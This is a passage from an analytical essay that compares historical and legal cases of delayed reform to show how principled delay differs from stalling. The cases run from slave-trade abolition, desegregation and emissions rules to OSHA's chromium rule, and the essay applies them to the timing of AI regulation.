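Mullen broadly supports the charge, writing that the amendment delayed abolition from 1792 until 1807, but he also concedes that immediate abolition was unlikely to pass in 1792. These claims are hard to reconcile, and his case is stronger for the later years. Within days of the debate, a London merchant wrote that he was glad "the negotiation is begun with Mr Dundas". Dundas kept insisting that abolition needed the cooperation of the colonial assemblies, which planters dominated. In 1794 he told Wilberforce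 that he had used all his influence to keep the question from coming up, at least during the war. He spoke against the 1796 bill, and all twelve Scottish members who voted against it were his political allies.

The historian Angela McCarthy (2022), in *Bad History*, answers that no single politician could have caused the delay. The king and most of the Lords opposed abolition, the Treasury needed revenue from the Caribbean to pay for the war, and a huge slave revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had frightened many members. She also notes that 31 Scottish members cast no vote in 1796, which would be surprising if Dundas controlled them. In *Historians, Activists and Britain's Slave Trade Abolition Debate*, McCarthy (2022) presents Dundas's timetable as a compromise between abolitionists who would accept five years at most and opponents who wanted ten more. Writing in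 The Herald, she adds that the planters' agents hated both gradual and immediate abolition. One of Mullen's own sources supports her on this, as it records Jamaica's agent in London advising the planters' lawyers that immediate abolition would have failed and that the gradual kind was "more dangerous to the Colonies".

The vote totals allow a rough estimate of what would have happened without the amendment. If the 85 members who opposed any abolition voted for "gradually" as the lesser evil, then about 108 of its 193 supporters were gradualists, and the 125 members who wanted immediate abolition would have needed about 35 of them to carry the original motion. Nobody has a list of how members voted that night, but letters in which gradualists said what they would have done about the original motion would do much to settle the question.

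Letters in which Dundas asked his allies to attend and vote would be useful evidence of his part in the bill's defeat in 1796. Three members could have reversed the result by changing sides. But Wilberforce complained that ten or twelve of his supporters were in the country or at the opera, so several factors were each enough to defeat the bill.

The strongest objection to blaming Dundas for the full delay is that the Lords might have blocked abolition anyway. In 1794 they rejected a bill that would have ended only the trade to foreign colonies. McCarthy cites an estimate that Dundas influenced eleven Scottish peers, but even if all eleven had switched sides in the 1792 vote on the inquiry, the Lords would still have approved it. To show that Dundas prolonged the trade by a decade, a historian would need evidence, such as peers' letters or lists of their intentions, that the Lords would have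 accepted a bill if he had backed it.

On the present evidence, Dundas's 1792 amendment probably did not delay abolition. By 1800, however, he was stalling, even if the Lords would have blocked the reform without him. The date he had proposed for ending the trade, 1 January 1800, passed without a law. A few weeks later, Wilberforce sought his support for suspending the trade for five to seven years and did not get it. Dundas also insisted on the planters' cooperation, which gave a veto to people who profited from the trade. The war was a real constraint, but the government was also a large buyer of enslaved people, purchasing about 13,400 men for its Caribbean regiments between 1795 and 1808.

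Kant's permission to wait would not have covered him either, because it does not extend to new acquisitions, and every extra year of the trade meant new captives.

### Heyrick's case against gradualism

Many abolitionists had expected slavery to die out once planters could no longer buy captives. In 1824 about 800,000 people in the British West Indies were still enslaved, and the leading campaigners were petitioning Parliament for gradual emancipation. In *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824), Elizabeth Heyrick attacked this policy as unjust and self-defeating.

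Heyrick argued on moral grounds that the planters' interests are irrelevant to whether enslaved people should be free. A person who has long held stolen property does not gain a better claim to it because returning it would ruin him. She thought freedom would never come if it had to wait until planters saw it as in their interest.

She then argued that gradualism weakens the movement that adopts it. In her view, people make great efforts only while they feel strongly, and strong feelings soon fade, so a campaign has its best chance when the public first understands a wrong. An opponent who wins a delay at that moment may not need to win anything else. People get used to hearing about cruelty and come to tolerate it, so a distant goal produces "gradual indifference". The gradual plans of her day would also have freed only the children of enslaved people, and she thought the public would care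 less about people not yet born than about those already suffering.

Gradualists replied that a modest demand would provoke less resistance. Heyrick answered that the planters were just as furious about gradual emancipation, so the abolitionists had weakened their demand for nothing. The 1792 letters of Jamaica's agent support her claim about the planters' attitude. But abolitionists also had to persuade members of Parliament, and the gradual motion of 1792 won over some who would probably have rejected an immediate one. Wilberforce spent the next few years reminding the Commons that it had already agreed to end the trade.

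Later events fit her prediction that enthusiasm would fade, though they don't prove it. Public support collapsed after the enormous petition campaign of 1792, but the French Revolution, the war and the government's suspicion of all reformers would probably have caused much of that collapse anyway.

Heyrick also rejected the claim that enslaved people were not ready for freedom. She argued that slavery had caused any unfitness that existed, so more slavery could hardly cure it. In the terms used earlier, any such unfitness was a self-made constraint. She compared a slaveholder who cited it to someone who keeps a patient in a pest house until the patient has learned to enjoy fresh air.

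Demands for "immediate" abolition left room for law and preparation. Heyrick wanted the same laws that restrained white colonists to apply to freed people at once. Her practical plan was a boycott of West Indian sugar, which she thought would work if a tenth of the British population joined. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wrote in 1831 that abolition would be gradual however urgently people demanded it, but he and other "immediatists" refused to accept slavery as legitimate in the meantime. An immediatist could therefore allow that courts and schools take time to build, provided that the work started at once and nobody treated slavery as lawful while it continued.

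In 1830 a women's society in Birmingham threatened to withhold its donation unless the national anti-slavery society dropped the word "gradual" from its name. The national society removed the word that year.

### Two schedules for ending slavery

Some legislatures wrote a delay into their laws abolishing slavery. Pennsylvania passed the first such law in the United States in 1780, and Britain passed one for most of its colonies in 1833.

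| | Pennsylvania | British colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 March 1780 | 1 August 1834 |
| Free at once | Nobody already enslaved, unless the owner failed to register them | Children under six |
| Had to wait | Children born after the act, who served their mother's owner until they were 28 | Everyone else, as unpaid "apprentices" of their former owners |
| Planned end of service | Each child's 28th birthday, from 1808 | 1838 for most domestic workers, 1840 for field workers |
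| Money for owners | None | £20 million |
| Money for the enslaved | None | None |
| Actual end | 1847, when the state freed the last people in slavery | 1 August 1838 for all apprentices |

Both schedules had an advantage over the resolution of 1792, because they took effect without a further vote. A child born in Philadelphia in 1781 became free in 1809 whether or not legislators still cared about abolition. The number of enslaved people in Pennsylvania fell from 3,737 in the 1790 census to 64 in 1840.

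Pennsylvania's gradual abolition act cost taxpayers nothing and slaveholders little. Slaveholders kept for life everyone they had registered, and children later born to enslaved women had to work for them through many of their strongest years. An earlier draft would have freed these children at 18 if female and 21 if male. The final act held them until 28, which took ten more years from each woman and seven from each man. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in "Philanthropy at Bargain Prices" (1974) that schemes like this made enslaved people pay most of the cost of their own emancipation.

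In Britain, taxpayers shared the cost of abolition. The £20 million paid to slave owners was about two-fifths of the government's yearly spending, and the owners also got up to 45 hours a week of unpaid labour from each apprentice. Ministers defended apprenticeship as a preparation for freedom, but Parliament spent very little on that preparation. Its grants for schools, which began in 1835, never exceeded £30,000 a year.

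The colonies also provided a test of whether the delay was necessary. Antigua and Bermuda chose to skip apprenticeship and freed everyone on 1 August 1834, and the disorder that planters elsewhere had predicted did not follow. Antigua had little spare land, so most freed people had to keep working on the estates. Planters in Jamaica, where people could more easily leave to farm for themselves, had more reason to fear losing workers. But that fear was about wages and profits and had little to do with whether people were ready for freedom.

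Apprenticeship ended two years early for field workers because campaigners kept watching it. Joseph Sturge, a Quaker merchant, travelled to the Caribbean and published evidence that magistrates were sending apprentices to be flogged and put on treadmills. Under public pressure in Britain, the colonial assemblies freed all the apprentices in 1838. The public did not lose interest once there was a schedule, as Heyrick had feared it would, perhaps because abolitionists had a near date to defend and abuses they could document.

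A schedule can also encourage people to do more of what it will eventually forbid. In 1792 Denmark announced that it would ban its slave trade from 1803, and McCarthy notes that traders took more captives from Africa in the interval than ever before. Some Pennsylvania slaveholders sent pregnant women out of the state so that their children would be born into slavery, until legislators banned the practice in 1788. An AI law that exempts products already on sale gives companies a similar, though far less cruel, incentive to release products before the law takes effect.

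### "All deliberate speed"

In May 1954 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. It ruled on the remedy in May 1955, in *Brown II*, and told lower courts to have Black children admitted "with all deliberate speed".

On paper, the decision was close to a rule for principled delay. School boards had to make "a prompt and reasonable start". To get more time after that, they had to prove that they needed it in the public interest and that they were complying in good faith. The Court let judges consider practical problems, such as buildings, buses, staff and the redrawing of school districts, but said that disagreement with the ruling was no excuse.

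However, the Court set no final date and did not define a desegregated school system. Local federal judges had to decide whether each board's reasons for delay were good enough, and many of these judges belonged to communities that opposed the ruling. A case reached a judge only if Black families sued, at the risk of losing their jobs or worse, so a school board that did nothing could often wait years before it had to justify itself.

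In the 1964–65 school year, about 2.3% of Black pupils in the eleven states of the former Confederacy attended a school with any white pupils, according to Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991). State laws let officials assign pupils one by one on supposedly neutral grounds, which kept nearly all Black pupils in segregated schools. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools from 1959 to 1964 rather than integrate them.

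In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, and mobs gathered. The school board then asked to postpone integration for two and a half years because of the turmoil. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) the Supreme Court accepted that the board had acted in good faith and that the turmoil was real, but it refused the delay. It reasoned that state officials had done much to cause the turmoil, so the state could not use it as a reason to deny the students their rights. Cohen's kidnapper argument leads to the same conclusion, though the Court also had the simpler ground that a school board is an agent of the state.

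Desegregation sped up when delay began to cost school districts money. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold funds from segregated schools, and Congress greatly increased those funds the next year. By 1968–69, the share of Black pupils in mixed schools had reached 32%. The federal government supported giving about thirty Mississippi districts more time to prepare their plans. But in October 1969, in *Alexander v. Holmes County Board of Education*, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that "all deliberate speed" was no longer permissible and that every district had to end its dual school system "at once". By 1970–71, the share of Black pupils in mixed schools was about 86%.

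These figures count a school as mixed even if it has only one white pupil, and many white families moved to private schools, so the figures overstate how much integration took place. They are still strong evidence about the reasons for the delay. Boards had supposedly needed fourteen years to sort out bus routes and district boundaries, but these changed within two years once judges and federal officials insisted. Some of the practical problems were real, but they could not have taken nearly fourteen years to solve.

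*Brown II* was right to put the burden of proof on school boards, but the burden failed mainly because so few people made boards meet it. A better order might have given each district a deadline, required yearly figures on how many children had moved, and cut off funding automatically if the numbers did not change.

### King's reply to those who counselled waiting

In April 1963 eight white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, published a statement calling the civil rights demonstrations there "unwise and untimely". Martin Luther King Jr., in jail for marching, replied in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" that for Black Americans the word "Wait" had "almost always meant 'Never'".

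This is partly an argument from experience. If people have often promised to change later and have seldom done so, another such promise is weak evidence that they will. King had a recent example from Birmingham, where merchants had promised to take down their segregation signs and his allies had called off demonstrations in return. A few signs came down briefly and the rest stayed up.

Moderates also told King that Black people would get equal rights eventually and that he was in too much of a hurry. He answered that time itself is neutral and that people can use it well or badly. Someone who recommends waiting therefore has to say who will do what in the meantime.

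Martin Luther King accepted some delays. His own organisation had twice postponed the Birmingham campaign, first until after the city's mayoral election and then until after the run-off, to keep the protests from becoming an election issue. Each postponement had a reason and ended with a known event, and the people waiting for their rights had chosen it. But King objected to white moderates who thought they could "set the timetable for another man's freedom".

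### How far the comparison with AI goes

Slavery and segregation were certain and present wrongs. Dundas did not claim that more research might show the slave trade to be harmless, and no study of bus routes could have justified segregation. People disputed the effects of ending these practices. Many AI rules, by contrast, guard against harm that may never happen, such as a future model helping someone build a biological weapon. Waiting can show that such a rule is unnecessary or targets the wrong danger. Heyrick and King had good reason to treat calls for further study as evasion, but a regulator who is unsure how a new technology will behave may need the information.

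The contrast is weaker for rules against harm that is already happening, such as racial bias in hiring software, because another year of delay then harms identifiable people. That harm is still far smaller than enslavement, and an AI company that asks for an extra year to run its tests is not morally equivalent to a slave trader.

Britain could end its role in the slave trade largely by forbidding its ships to take part, which required no new technology. But a rule that requires companies to test AI models depends on reliable tests and trained staff. Delay is harder to justify for AI rules that only forbid something, such as the AI Act's ban on certain practices, because they are closer to the slave-trade ban.

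Enslaved people could not vote, and Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting, so the people harmed by the delay had almost no influence over it. The people AI rules protect can usually vote, although job applicants and people not yet born have much less influence over a deadline than an industry does.

These examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the gradual reforms that became scandals and forget phase-ins that worked, including some staged limits on car emissions. The history of slavery and segregation therefore cannot show how often gradualism fails. It is more useful for understanding how a delay goes wrong, either because the people who benefit from it control when it ends or because nobody checks whether the promised preparation is happening.

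## How does the law separate inability from unwillingness?

Courts and treaty bodies often have to decide whether a party that admits a duty is really unable to perform it yet. They cannot observe motives directly, so they usually require the party that wants more time to prove something outsiders can check. Human rights law, US law on car exhaust and US law on delay by government agencies each require a different kind of proof.

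### Rights that a poor state cannot deliver at once

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, covers rights including those to health care, schooling, housing and social security. Many governments that joined could not afford to provide all of this. Article 2 therefore requires each state to take steps, using the maximum of its available resources, towards "achieving progressively" the full realisation of these rights. Lawyers call this the duty of progressive realisation.

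Article 2 contains no date, but the UN committee that monitors the treaty ruled out indefinite delay in 1990, in an official interpretation called General Comment 3. The committee accepted that states need flexibility but held that they must move as quickly and effectively as they can. Two duties apply immediately. A state may not discriminate in what it provides, and it must begin to take "deliberate, concrete and targeted" steps within a reasonably short time of joining. The treaty is more exact about primary schools. Under Article 14, a state that cannot yet offer free, compulsory primary education has two years to adopt a detailed plan, which must set the number of years the work will take.

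The International Commission of Jurists' *Maastricht Guidelines on Violations of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1997), drawn up by more than thirty experts, set out when a state violates the treaty. Under guideline 13, a government that blames circumstances beyond its control has to prove that they prevent it from complying. For example, an earthquake that temporarily closes a school is beyond the government's control, but a government that abolishes a social security scheme without an adequate replacement may be unwilling to do its duty.

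A harder case is a government that had some money but spent it on something else. The treaty's reference to the maximum of available resources helps, because a health ministry with an empty budget cannot claim that the state lacked money if the treasury has just paid for a new presidential palace. But somebody still has to judge how much of the national budget was "available" for clinics, and the guidelines give no formula.

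Guideline 8 resembles Gilabert's dynamic duties. It requires the state to take some steps immediately and others as soon as possible, and to demonstrate "measurable progress" towards the full right. The experts also count it as a violation when a state fails to monitor progress with suitable indicators, or fails to promptly remove an obstacle that it has a duty to remove.

Guideline 9 requires a state to meet a minimum core of obligations at once. If any significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the state is presumably violating the treaty. The International Commission of Jurists applies the minimum core regardless of a country's resources. General Comment 3 more leniently let a state blame a lack of resources if it could show that it had made every effort to use all its resources to meet the minimum core first.

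The committee's version seems better as a test of fault. A government in a famine may be unable to feed everyone, and blaming it for that would ignore the distinction guideline 13 draws between inability and unwillingness. The stricter version may still be useful for identifying countries whose people need help from abroad. In 2000 the committee itself adopted a strict version for the right to health.

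Guideline 14 counts as a violation any deliberate measure that reduces the protection of a right. It also covers a calculated halt to progress, unless the treaty permits the limitation or the state lacks resources or faces an overwhelming outside event. General Comment 3 likewise requires states to fully justify deliberate backward steps. A government that withdraws a protection deserves more suspicion than one that has never provided it, because it has already shown that it could provide the protection and so has to explain what has changed.

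South Africa's constitution uses similar language about health care, and in 2002 its Constitutional Court applied it to a delay. The government was supplying nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby at birth, at only two public sites in each province, although the manufacturer had offered it free for five years. The government wanted to study the results before expanding the programme and argued that most hospitals lacked the staff to test and counsel mothers. The judges accepted that many hospitals were unprepared but found this was no reason to stop doctors at the prepared ones from prescribing the drug. They ordered the government to lift the restriction and extend testing and counselling to other sites. The EU's privacy bodies made a similar point about the AI Act when they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for transparency duties.

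### The 1975 deadline for cleaner cars

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90% by the 1975 model year, compared with 1970 models, and to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. No manufacturer knew how to do this when the law passed. Congress set the deadline to make them find out, and a company that missed it could not sell its new cars.

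Congress had some reason to distrust the car industry's claims about technology. The Justice Department had accused the main American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls, and in 1969 they settled the lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing.

Some companies might nevertheless try hard and fail, so Congress let them apply for a single one-year suspension. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant it only if four conditions were met:

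- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The company had made all good-faith efforts to meet the standards.
- The company had established that the necessary technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough.
- Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information available to the EPA showed that the technology existed.

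The good-faith condition stopped a company from neglecting the research and then using that as an excuse. The Academy's study gave the EPA evidence that the manufacturers did not control. Even if a company met all four conditions, the EPA had to set interim standards as strict as the available technology allowed, taking account of cost.

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler applied in the spring of 1972. In May the head of the EPA, William Ruckelshaus, turned them all down because they had not proved that the technology was unavailable. The companies went to court. In February 1973, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to him.

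Almost none of the hundreds of test cars had met the 1975 limits, and the Academy had reported in January 1972 that the technology was not yet available. Ruckelshaus had reached his conclusion by adjusting the test results, for example by assuming that drivers would replace a worn-out catalyst. Judge Harold Leventhal agreed that the companies had the burden of proof, but he thought they had produced enough evidence to shift part of it to the EPA, which now had to show that its predictions were reliable.

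Leventhal also thought it was worse for the EPA to wrongly refuse a suspension than to wrongly grant one. A wrong refusal might force a large manufacturer to stop production, with heavy losses for workers and the wider economy. If the EPA wrongly granted a suspension, the air would be somewhat dirtier for a year than it could have been, and interim standards would limit the damage. But he thought the law could require manufacturers to offer fewer models and less choice of engine, as long as they could still meet the general demand for cars.

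He was also worried about Ford, which seemed to be ahead of its American rivals. The EPA's lawyers had suggested that the agency could relax the standards later if companies failed to meet them. Ford might then have built costlier, less responsive cars to meet a rule that its lagging competitors would escape.

In April 1973, after new hearings, Ruckelshaus suspended the 1975 standards for a year. The interim limits were much looser than the original ones but allowed only about half of what 1974 models could emit. He set stricter limits for California so that manufacturers would have to introduce catalytic converters there first.

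| | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| Interim limit in California | 0.9 | 9 |
| Interim limit in other states | 1.5 | 15 |

Catalytic converters arrived on most new American cars in the 1975 model year, the year of the original deadline. General Motors had warned that having to fit them to all its 1975 models might stop production completely, but it fitted them to nearly all of those cars, partly because they let its engineers tune engines for better fuel economy. This shows that the warning was exaggerated, but not that the manufacturers could have met the original limits that year, since cars with the first converters only had to meet the interim ones.

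The 1973 suspension was a well-designed response to a real obstacle. It was short, the applicants had to support it with evidence, and drivers got cleaner cars in the meantime. But more delays followed. Congress extended the interim limits in 1974, the EPA granted another year in 1975 because it feared that converters would emit sulphuric acid, and Congress rewrote the schedule in 1977. The original hydrocarbon limit finally applied to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models, with waivers for some. Congress relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides.

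### When a government agency is slow

Sometimes the regulator is late. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how American federal agencies work, lets courts compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but it does not define unreasonable delay.

In 1984 the appeals court in Washington drew up a list of six considerations in *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, a case about the communications regulator's slowness in dealing with alleged telephone overcharges. Most federal courts now use these "TRAC factors". Tutt, Callahan and colleagues, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, reproduce the list from a recent immigration case. In plainer words, it runs:

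1. The time an agency takes to decide must follow a "rule of reason".
2. If Congress has set a timetable or otherwise indicated how fast the agency should work, that may help to define what is reasonable.
3. Courts should accept less delay where people's health or welfare is in danger than where a rule only concerns economic matters.
4. The court should consider how speeding up one task would affect others that are equally or more important.
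5. The court should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. The court can find a delay unreasonable without finding that the agency behaved improperly.

The sixth factor separates delay from motive, much as the definition of stalling does. The list is otherwise less demanding than the Clean Air Act was. An agency does not have to prove that it tried in good faith or that the task was impossible, and a judge decides how much weight to give each factor.

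### Ten missed dates for a chromium rule

Judges weighed such considerations in a dispute over hexavalent chromium, which industry uses in chrome plating, stainless steel welding and wood preservation. People who inhale it have a higher risk of lung cancer. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, limited workers' exposure to 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It took this limit from a 1943 recommendation based on reports from the 1920s, none of which considered cancer. Government researchers soon urged a limit about fifty times lower.

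In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao*, Chief Judge Becker (2002) recounts what followed. In 1993 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned OSHA for an emergency limit of 0.5 micrograms. OSHA refused to use its emergency powers, but agreed there was clear evidence of excess lung cancer at the existing limit. It promised to publish a proposed rule by March 1995. OSHA had then accepted an obligation to act, but it repeatedly postponed the date.

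| When OSHA announced it | New target for a proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Reply to the petition | March 1995 |
| A month later | May 1995 |
| By May 1995 | December 1995 |
| November 1995 | July 1996 |
| May 1996 | June 1997 |
| November 1996 | September 1997 |
| April 1997 | September 1998 |
| By the 1998 court ruling | September 1999 |
| November 1999 | June 2001 |
| November 2000 | September 2001 |
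| December 2001 | "To be determined" |

Each target was at most about two years away when OSHA announced it, so the delay always looked modest unless someone compared the latest target with the earlier ones.

In 1996 OSHA acknowledged that nobody seemed to dispute that the limit was too high. The Crump Report, a risk assessment OSHA had commissioned, estimated that 45 years of work at the legal limit would cause between 88 and 342 extra cancer deaths per thousand workers. In late 1997 Public Citizen and a trade union asked the federal appeals court in Philadelphia to compel OSHA to act.

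The court refused in 1998, for reasons that were respectable at the time. The Crump Report had not controlled for smoking or asbestos, both of which cause lung cancer. Few workers breathed chromium at the legal limit every working day for 45 years, and some wore respirators. Chromium compounds used in pigments might be less dangerous than others. The judges also thought OSHA knew far more about the science than they did and had wide discretion to set its priorities. OSHA had also promised a proposal by September 1999.

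### What changed the court's mind

OSHA missed that date too. The Johns Hopkins study, which industry groups had urged OSHA to wait for, was published in August 2000. It had smoking histories for most of the workers and better measurements of exposure, and it confirmed the raised risk of lung cancer. If uncertainty about smoking had been delaying the rule, work should then have sped up. Instead, OSHA postponed its proposal again and, in December 2001, reclassified the rule from a "high priority" to a "long-term action" with no date.

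Public Citizen returned to court. OSHA's lawyers argued that the agency had not finished evaluating the Hopkins study and that other experts should have a chance to criticise it. Becker was unconvinced. The study had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal two years earlier, no one had published a criticism of it since, and its results had first been presented publicly in 1995. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the agency to use the "best available evidence", so it does not need certainty before it acts. The parties had already raised the question about pigments in the first case, and Public Citizen pointed out that OSHA did not claim to have done anything since to resolve it.

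This part of the judgment is the most useful for telling principled delay from stalling. In 1998 OSHA had named an obstacle, and others then removed most of it. The agency did not speed up, and it gave the remaining uncertainty as a new reason to wait. Any study leaves some questions open, so an agency that is allowed to wait until all of them are answered never has to act.

OSHA also said that other priorities had delayed it. It had spent 1999 and 2000 on an ergonomics rule that the Clinton administration wanted to finish before leaving office. The Bush administration then froze new rules until its own appointees could review them, and after the September 2001 attacks the agency diverted staff to protect rescue workers. Becker took these reasons seriously, especially the last, and accepted that competing priorities "might explain slow progress", but not that they could justify an indefinite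 delay when OSHA itself admitted the risk was grave.

The word "indefinite" mattered because the court had asked about future delay as well as past delay. At the hearing in November 2002, OSHA's lawyer conceded that the agency might take another ten or twenty years to issue a rule, if it ever did. Courts had earlier objected to a three-year timetable for regulating ethylene oxide, a gas that endangered hospital workers, and to six years for the metal cadmium. OSHA had gone nine years without proposing a rule, which was longer than any delay a court had reviewed and allowed.

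On 4 December 2002, a month after the hearing, OSHA announced it was starting work on the rule. Becker thought the judges' obvious displeasure had prompted this. The court published its ruling anyway, because the announcement contained no timetable. It gave the parties sixty days to agree on a timetable with the help of a senior judge, and said it would impose its own if they couldn't agree.

In 2003 the court ordered OSHA to propose a rule by October 2004 and finish it by January 2006, and later extended the final deadline by a few weeks. OSHA proposed a limit of 1 microgram of chromium per cubic metre. In February 2006 it settled on 5 micrograms, about a tenth of the old limit, because it judged that some industries could not feasibly go lower. Employers had until 2010 to install ventilation and other engineering controls. Public Citizen had waited thirteen years for the rule, but OSHA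 finished it about three years after the court set deadlines.

Leventhal gave the car industry the benefit of scientific doubt but Becker did not give it to OSHA. The two rulings can be reconciled because the delays were different. The carmakers were asking for one year, during which tighter interim limits would apply. OSHA would not name a date, and until it acted, workers had only a limit that the agency considered inadequate. A court can reasonably be generous about uncertain evidence when the delay is short and the people at risk have some protection.

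### Are the TRAC factors too easy to satisfy?

A court intervened only after OSHA had missed ten dates, and most agencies sued for delay fare better in court than OSHA did. Gavoor and Platt (2025), in *Agency Delay and the Courts*, call the TRAC factors "malleable and increasingly ineffective". They would replace the factors with a more structured analysis of how the agency operates, what deadlines Congress has set and how the delay affects the people the agency regulates.

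They also expect more delays, because the second Trump administration has cut the federal workforce while agencies' legal duties have stayed the same. This exposes a weakness in the fourth factor. An understaffed agency does have to neglect some tasks to perform others, and a judge who considers only that choice will usually let it stand. But if the government created the shortage, it is citing a constraint of its own making, and none of the listed factors requires the judge to consider that.

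A recent immigration case shows how the TRAC factors can work against someone who is waiting. In April 2021 Baoming Chen, a Chinese citizen living in the United States, applied for a waiver he needed before he could safely leave the country to collect a visa. After almost two years without an answer, he sued. The trial judge acknowledged that human welfare was "undoubtedly" at stake. But the immigration agency's lawyers said it generally dealt with applications in the order they arrived, and the judge accepted this as a rule of reason. She also said that helping Chen would only move him ahead of others in the queue, and she dismissed his case in June 2024.

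The argument about the queue has some merit, since a court cannot supply more immigration officers. But serving people in order does not make a wait reasonable, because an orderly queue can still be ten years long. If courts accepted the argument, every applicant would lose, however badly the agency had managed its work.

Chen filed an appeal on a Friday in August 2024, and the agency approved his application the following Monday. The appeals court then dismissed the case because there was nothing left to order. In February 2026 his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an agency can end such a case by approving the application, and whether courts should abandon the TRAC factors and apply the words of the statute. Tutt and colleagues argued that judges now require egregious delay although the Act says only "unreasonably", that they compare each agency with its own usual practice,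 and that they wrongly accept competing priorities as an excuse.

The objection to using an agency's habits as the benchmark is the strongest, because a consistently slow agency would then never count as late. The objection to considering competing priorities goes too far. An agency that gives priority to whoever sues first may harm people with more urgent claims, and a judge applying only the word "unreasonably" would probably have to consider that harm anyway.

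In *Waiver*, Solicitor General Sauer (2026) told the Court on 9 March that the government would not respond unless asked. On 30 March, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) declined to hear the case, without giving reasons or noting any dissent. The denial leaves lower courts free to keep using the factors, but it is not a ruling on whether those factors are sound.

A deadline set by Congress gives people like Chen a better argument. Some appeals courts hold that when an agency misses a statutory deadline, the action has been "unlawfully withheld" and judges must order it without weighing the agency's excuses. Others apply the TRAC factors even when the agency has missed a deadline. Legislators who want an agency to write an AI testing rule would therefore be wise to include a deadline.

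### Why a legislature can postpone its own law

A legislature that moves the date of its own law is not subject to most of these tests. The Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to compel agencies to act, but its definition of an agency excludes Congress. If Congress postpones a deadline, an agency that was about to miss it is back on schedule. The four conditions in the Clean Air Act bound the EPA and the carmakers, but Congress moved the dates in 1974 and 1977 without having to find that anyone had tried in good faith.

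A legislature can normally repeal its own laws, so it can also delay them, and one parliament usually cannot bind the next. Voters are left to judge whether a delay is justified, but they are busy and may not notice a changed date in an amending act.

Human rights law comes closest to an exception, because a treaty binds the whole state, including its parliament. Guidelines from the International Commission of Jurists list formally suspending legislation that people need to keep a right they currently enjoy as a possible violation. Someone could argue that a law against biased hiring software protects the right to work, and that postponing it violates the treaty. But if the law has not yet started to apply, applicants do not currently enjoy its protection, so they would have to argue instead that parliament had deliberately halted progress. The guidelines are an expert reading of the treaty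 and are not binding, and the UN committee can criticise a statute but cannot strike it down. The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but has never ratified it.

Constitutions can bind legislatures more firmly, so Southern states could not lawfully escape *Brown* by passing new statutes. In the European Union, the Court of Justice can annul a law that breaches the EU treaties or the Charter of Fundamental Rights. But courts generally leave lawmakers wide discretion over complicated technical policy, and anyone challenging a delay would have to show that a right required the rule by a particular date.

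A legislature can still make its own delays harder. In 1970 Congress did roughly what Kant wanted lawmakers to do when it wrote the conditions for a delay into the rule before anyone had applied for one. When the carmakers asked for more time, they had to argue about the evidence Congress had specified, and the EPA had to publish its reasons. Later Congresses could override those conditions only by passing a new law.

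## When is it worth waiting for more evidence about AI?

Until 2000, OSHA's best reason for delaying its chromium rule was that a better study was on the way. Governments often give a similar reason for delaying AI rules, and sometimes they are right to wait. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when it is worth delaying a decision to get more information.

### The option value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area. People do not yet know how much they will value the wilderness, and nobody can restore it once it is gone. A planner who approves the development now cannot use anything learned afterwards, but waiting leaves both options open. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop the land than one who ignores that prospect,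 even if the planner does not mind taking risks. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

The OECD calls the gain from waiting "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting has no such value if the commitment is easy to undo or if nobody will learn anything in the meantime.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a related argument about business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, a right to buy that the holder need not use. Building the factory uses up the option, so the company may do better to wait, even if the factory would make money on average.

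*The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this reasoning to AI bills. It argues that when a technology is new, legislators often do best to wait and see where problems arise. On this view, passing a law is the step that is hard to undo. But someone worried about AI can say the same about releasing a dangerous model, because once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that training produced), the developer cannot get them back. A legislature can repeal a law, although companies will not recover what they spent on complying with it. Option value favours postponing whichever step is harder to reverse, and that may be releasing the model rather than passing the law.

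### A worked example

Suppose a government suspects that a new kind of AI system is harmful. With probability 0.4 the system does harm worth 100 in each of two periods, and otherwise it does none. A rule would prevent all the harm at a cost of 30 a period, but the government could not withdraw it once adopted. The baseline for each option below is never having a rule.

If the government adopts the rule now, it prevents an expected harm of 0.4 × 100 = 40 in each period and pays 30. The net gain is 10 a period, or 20 in total.

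If the government waits, it gains nothing in period one. Suppose it is certain to learn the truth by period two. With probability 0.4 the harm is real, and the government then adopts the rule and gains 100 − 30 = 70. Otherwise it does not adopt the rule and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 70 = 28. This is more than 20 because the government never adopts a useless rule, although people go unprotected in period one.

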